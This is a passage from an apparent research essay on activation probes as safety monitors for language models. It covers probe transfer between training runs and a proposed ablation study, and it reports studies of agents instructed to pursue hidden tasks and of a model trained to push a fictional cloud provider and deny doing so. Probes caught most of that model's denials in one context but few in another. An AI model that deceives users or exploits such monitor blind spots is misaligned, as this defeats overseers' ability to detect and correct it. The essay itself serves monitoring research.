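If a new model doesn't represent the property in a form that the probe can read, the refitted probe will score poorly on held-out examples. The developer will then know that the monitor has failed, at least for the kinds of example in the test set.

### What recent probe studies found

Google has deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, drawing on findings from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026). The paper presents probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe uses activations that the model has already computed, so it adds very little computation. The best probes in the paper had error rates similar to those of a separate language model that read the same prompts, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

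The main difficulty was long inputs. A simple linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a harmful request of 50 tokens makes up only a ten-thousandth of the average over 500,000. A probe that scored windows of ten tokens and kept the highest score missed 3%, even though the researchers had trained it only on short texts. Training on long texts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. The window design is a reusable finding, as in the budget example, because developers can apply it to the next model after refitting the weights.

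Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 seeds, so their results also show how much a probe's performance depends on chance in training. Choosing the best seed on validation data typically lowered the test loss by only 0.003 compared with a middling seed, while the best design lowered it by 0.039 compared with the simple linear probe. They still recommend trying several seeds because results varied between individual seeds.

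False alarms are a larger problem for monitoring rare behaviour. Suppose 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million actions, it will flag 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real. Kramár and colleagues reduced errors by using the probe for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to a language model. This combination cost about a fiftieth as much as the language model alone and made fewer errors, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

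Refitting a probe for every model is only practical if the labelled examples can be reused. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) tested this by building a dataset of 163,016 conversations and fitting new probes on it for nine open models from three families. Each label says whether the assistant's last statement contradicts something earlier in the conversation. The labels depend only on the text, so they are the same for every model.

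They then tested the probes on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their normal work. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The strongest probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the best language-model monitors that saw only the agents' actions. Probes did much worse on the smallest model in each family and generally improved with model size. Performance also kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset.

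These agents had been told to misbehave, so the results may not hold for a model that misbehaves without being told to. A probe can also detect only what is active in the model at the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers, but only 2% of the same denials when the prompt said the customer used the free version. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have represented itself as having the goal when talking to free-version customers. A monitor that runs throughout deployment is therefore safer than a single audit beforehand.

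For the rarest behaviours, developers may have only a handful of examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, fitted probes for spam and dishonesty using 1 to 10 positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. This benefit almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positive examples. Doubling the positive examples with ones written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many synthetic examples as real ones made the probes worse.

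Larger models often needed fewer examples, which is encouraging. But spam is an easy concept for a language model, and adding negative examples slightly reduced the share of text-message spam that probes trained on emails caught. A few examples might not be enough to train a probe for a new kind of deception.

### Moving probes and steering vectors between runs

Researchers sometimes can't refit a probe, for instance when the only examples of a behaviour came from an earlier model. They could then try to transfer the old probe to the new model. How well the probe transfers also indicates how much the two runs have in common.

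The most direct evidence comes from *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, in which McCann compared nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters that differ only in pretraining seed. He trained an SAE on one run and applied it to the others. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation. He then fitted a rotation between the runs on a single batch of text, and the SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the rotated activations.

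This is weaker evidence for shared features than it seems. In McCann's smaller test model, an SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Good reconstruction may therefore show only that the rotation lined up the directions of high variance. A better test is whether the features fire on the same tokens. In the Pythia models, the average correlation rose from close to zero before rotation to only 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation therefore recovers some real correspondence between the features but leaves much of the difference unexplained.

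McCann also took steering vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one run's model and added them to the other runs' models without rotating them. They changed those models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. He calls this inverted transfer, but he measured it with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the size of a change and not its direction. The vectors may therefore have disrupted the other models without pushing them the opposite way.

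In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a refusal direction from another run worked nearly as well as the model's own after a rotation. Together with the study in which unrotated vectors failed, this result suggests that steering vectors can transfer between pretraining runs if researchers first align the activations. However, the successful case covers only one behaviour in models with 1 billion parameters.

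Most other studies move directions between different models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted linear maps between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model on neutral text, then used them to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if the model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the transferred probe has 0.90, they exceed chance (0.5) by 0.47 and 0.40, so the transferred probe keeps 0.40/0.47, or 85%. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect. In 11 of 12 cases, this was a smaller share than the transferred probe kept.

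The gap partly reflects the scale, because AUROCs near 1 leave little room for differences. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79%, which was still more than steering in 9 of the 12 cases. A linear map that isn't a rotation also has to treat the two kinds of direction differently. If M carries activations from model A to model B, and N carries them back, then

steering vector in B = M × (steering vector in A)

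probe in B = Nᵀ × (probe in A)

For a pure rotation, Nᵀ equals M and the two rules agree. A rotation may be nearly enough for steering, since *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that rotations recovered 81% to 92% of the best linear map's effect across language and image models.

Even within one model, the best probe wasn't the best steering vector. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference between average activations, with the same side effects on other text. A direction can predict a behaviour without having much influence on it. Such a direction is good enough for a monitor, but a team that chooses its targets by causal effect has to measure that effect by intervening on the model, because a probe's accuracy doesn't measure it.

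Safety probes transfer less evenly than these averages suggest. Lee and Kondor moved probes from a Qwen model to a Mistral model without labels for the second model. The AUROC was 0.97 for sentiment and 0.93 for toxicity, but only 0.67 for jailbreak attempts. A developer who checked only the toxicity probe would have overestimated the jailbreak probe, so each transferred probe needs its own test on the new model.

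Probes are easier to reuse when the model changes less. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the direction for safety turned by about 30° to 35° when developers trained a base model further on another model's outputs. Probes fitted to the base model still kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the two classes. Developers can probably keep using a probe for a while after small updates. After a new pretraining run, they should refit it or at least align the new model's activations with the old model's.

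### An affordable test

A fairly small experiment could test whether variable parts are more relevant to safety. It wouldn't require any pretraining, because Chang and colleagues have released the models they trained to refuse harmful requests, with three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes.

Researchers would first score how reproducible each head, neuron or SAE feature is across training runs that use the same recipe, and subtract the score that unrelated components would get. Each pretraining run has at least two versions that differ only in the order of the post-training examples. A neuron in one version should match the same neuron in the other, so the share of neurons that don't match would measure how often the matching method fails.

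The researchers would then ablate each component in every run and record the rise in average loss on ordinary text and the change in refusals of harmful requests. Doing this in one run isn't enough, because when McCann aligned five small networks and used ablation effects in one to predict those in the others, the correlations were only between 0.52 and 0.69. Sampling many full responses for every component would take too long, so the researchers could first measure the probability that a response begins with a refusal, then sample full responses for the components with the largest effects and for a random comparison group. Testing harmless requests too would show whether an ablation weakens refusals specifically or damages the model in general.

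A simple regression could combine these measurements:

harm = layer + β × variability + γ × activation frequency + δ × rise in loss

Here "harm" is the size of the change in refusals, and each layer has its own constant, so components are compared only within a layer. Activation frequency matters because a component that rarely fires is harder to match and has less chance to affect anything. For attention heads, which are never off, the share of attention that doesn't go to the first token could take its place. The experiment is meant to estimate β. If β is positive, variable parts affect refusals more than equally active and equally important stable ones. Leaving out the rise in loss would show whether variable parts affect refusals more overall.

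The researchers need to check for redundancy separately. They could group components of one run that have nearly the same output, ablate each group together, and see whether β changes. If β is positive for single components but about zero for groups, the stable components looked unimportant only because others compensated when one was removed.

Idle components could also hide the effect. McCann found that ablating two heads in his small model changed almost nothing. He explains that the weights of such heads differ between runs because training doesn't push them toward the same values. Many heads like these would make variable parts look harmless on average, even if the variable parts that do something were unusually dangerous. It would help to repeat the analysis with only the components that have a clear effect, choosing them on half of the prompts and measuring them on the other half so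 that chance results in the selection don't inflate the measured effects.

The number of runs matters more than the number of components, because components of one network aren't independent. Chang and colleagues found that comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the wrong answer 23% of the time about which recipe fails more often. Three runs of one recipe would therefore be only a pilot. Using all 25 recipes would give 25 estimates of β, and if their standard deviation were 0.2, the standard error of their average would be 0.04.

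The same data would give a rough value for s in the budget example, namely the variable components' share of all measured effects on refusal. Ablation effects don't add up exactly, so this estimate would be more useful for telling 20% from 80% than 60% from 70%.

Refusal, however, is a common behaviour with known triggers, and the worry about variable parts is mainly about rare behaviours. To imitate a rare behaviour harmlessly, researchers could fine-tune every run on the same few examples of answering with a fixed phrase whenever an odd string appears, then repeat the ablations on prompts that contain the string. The behaviour would come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining, but researchers would know its trigger in advance and could vary the number of examples to see whether rarer behaviours depend on less reproducible parts.
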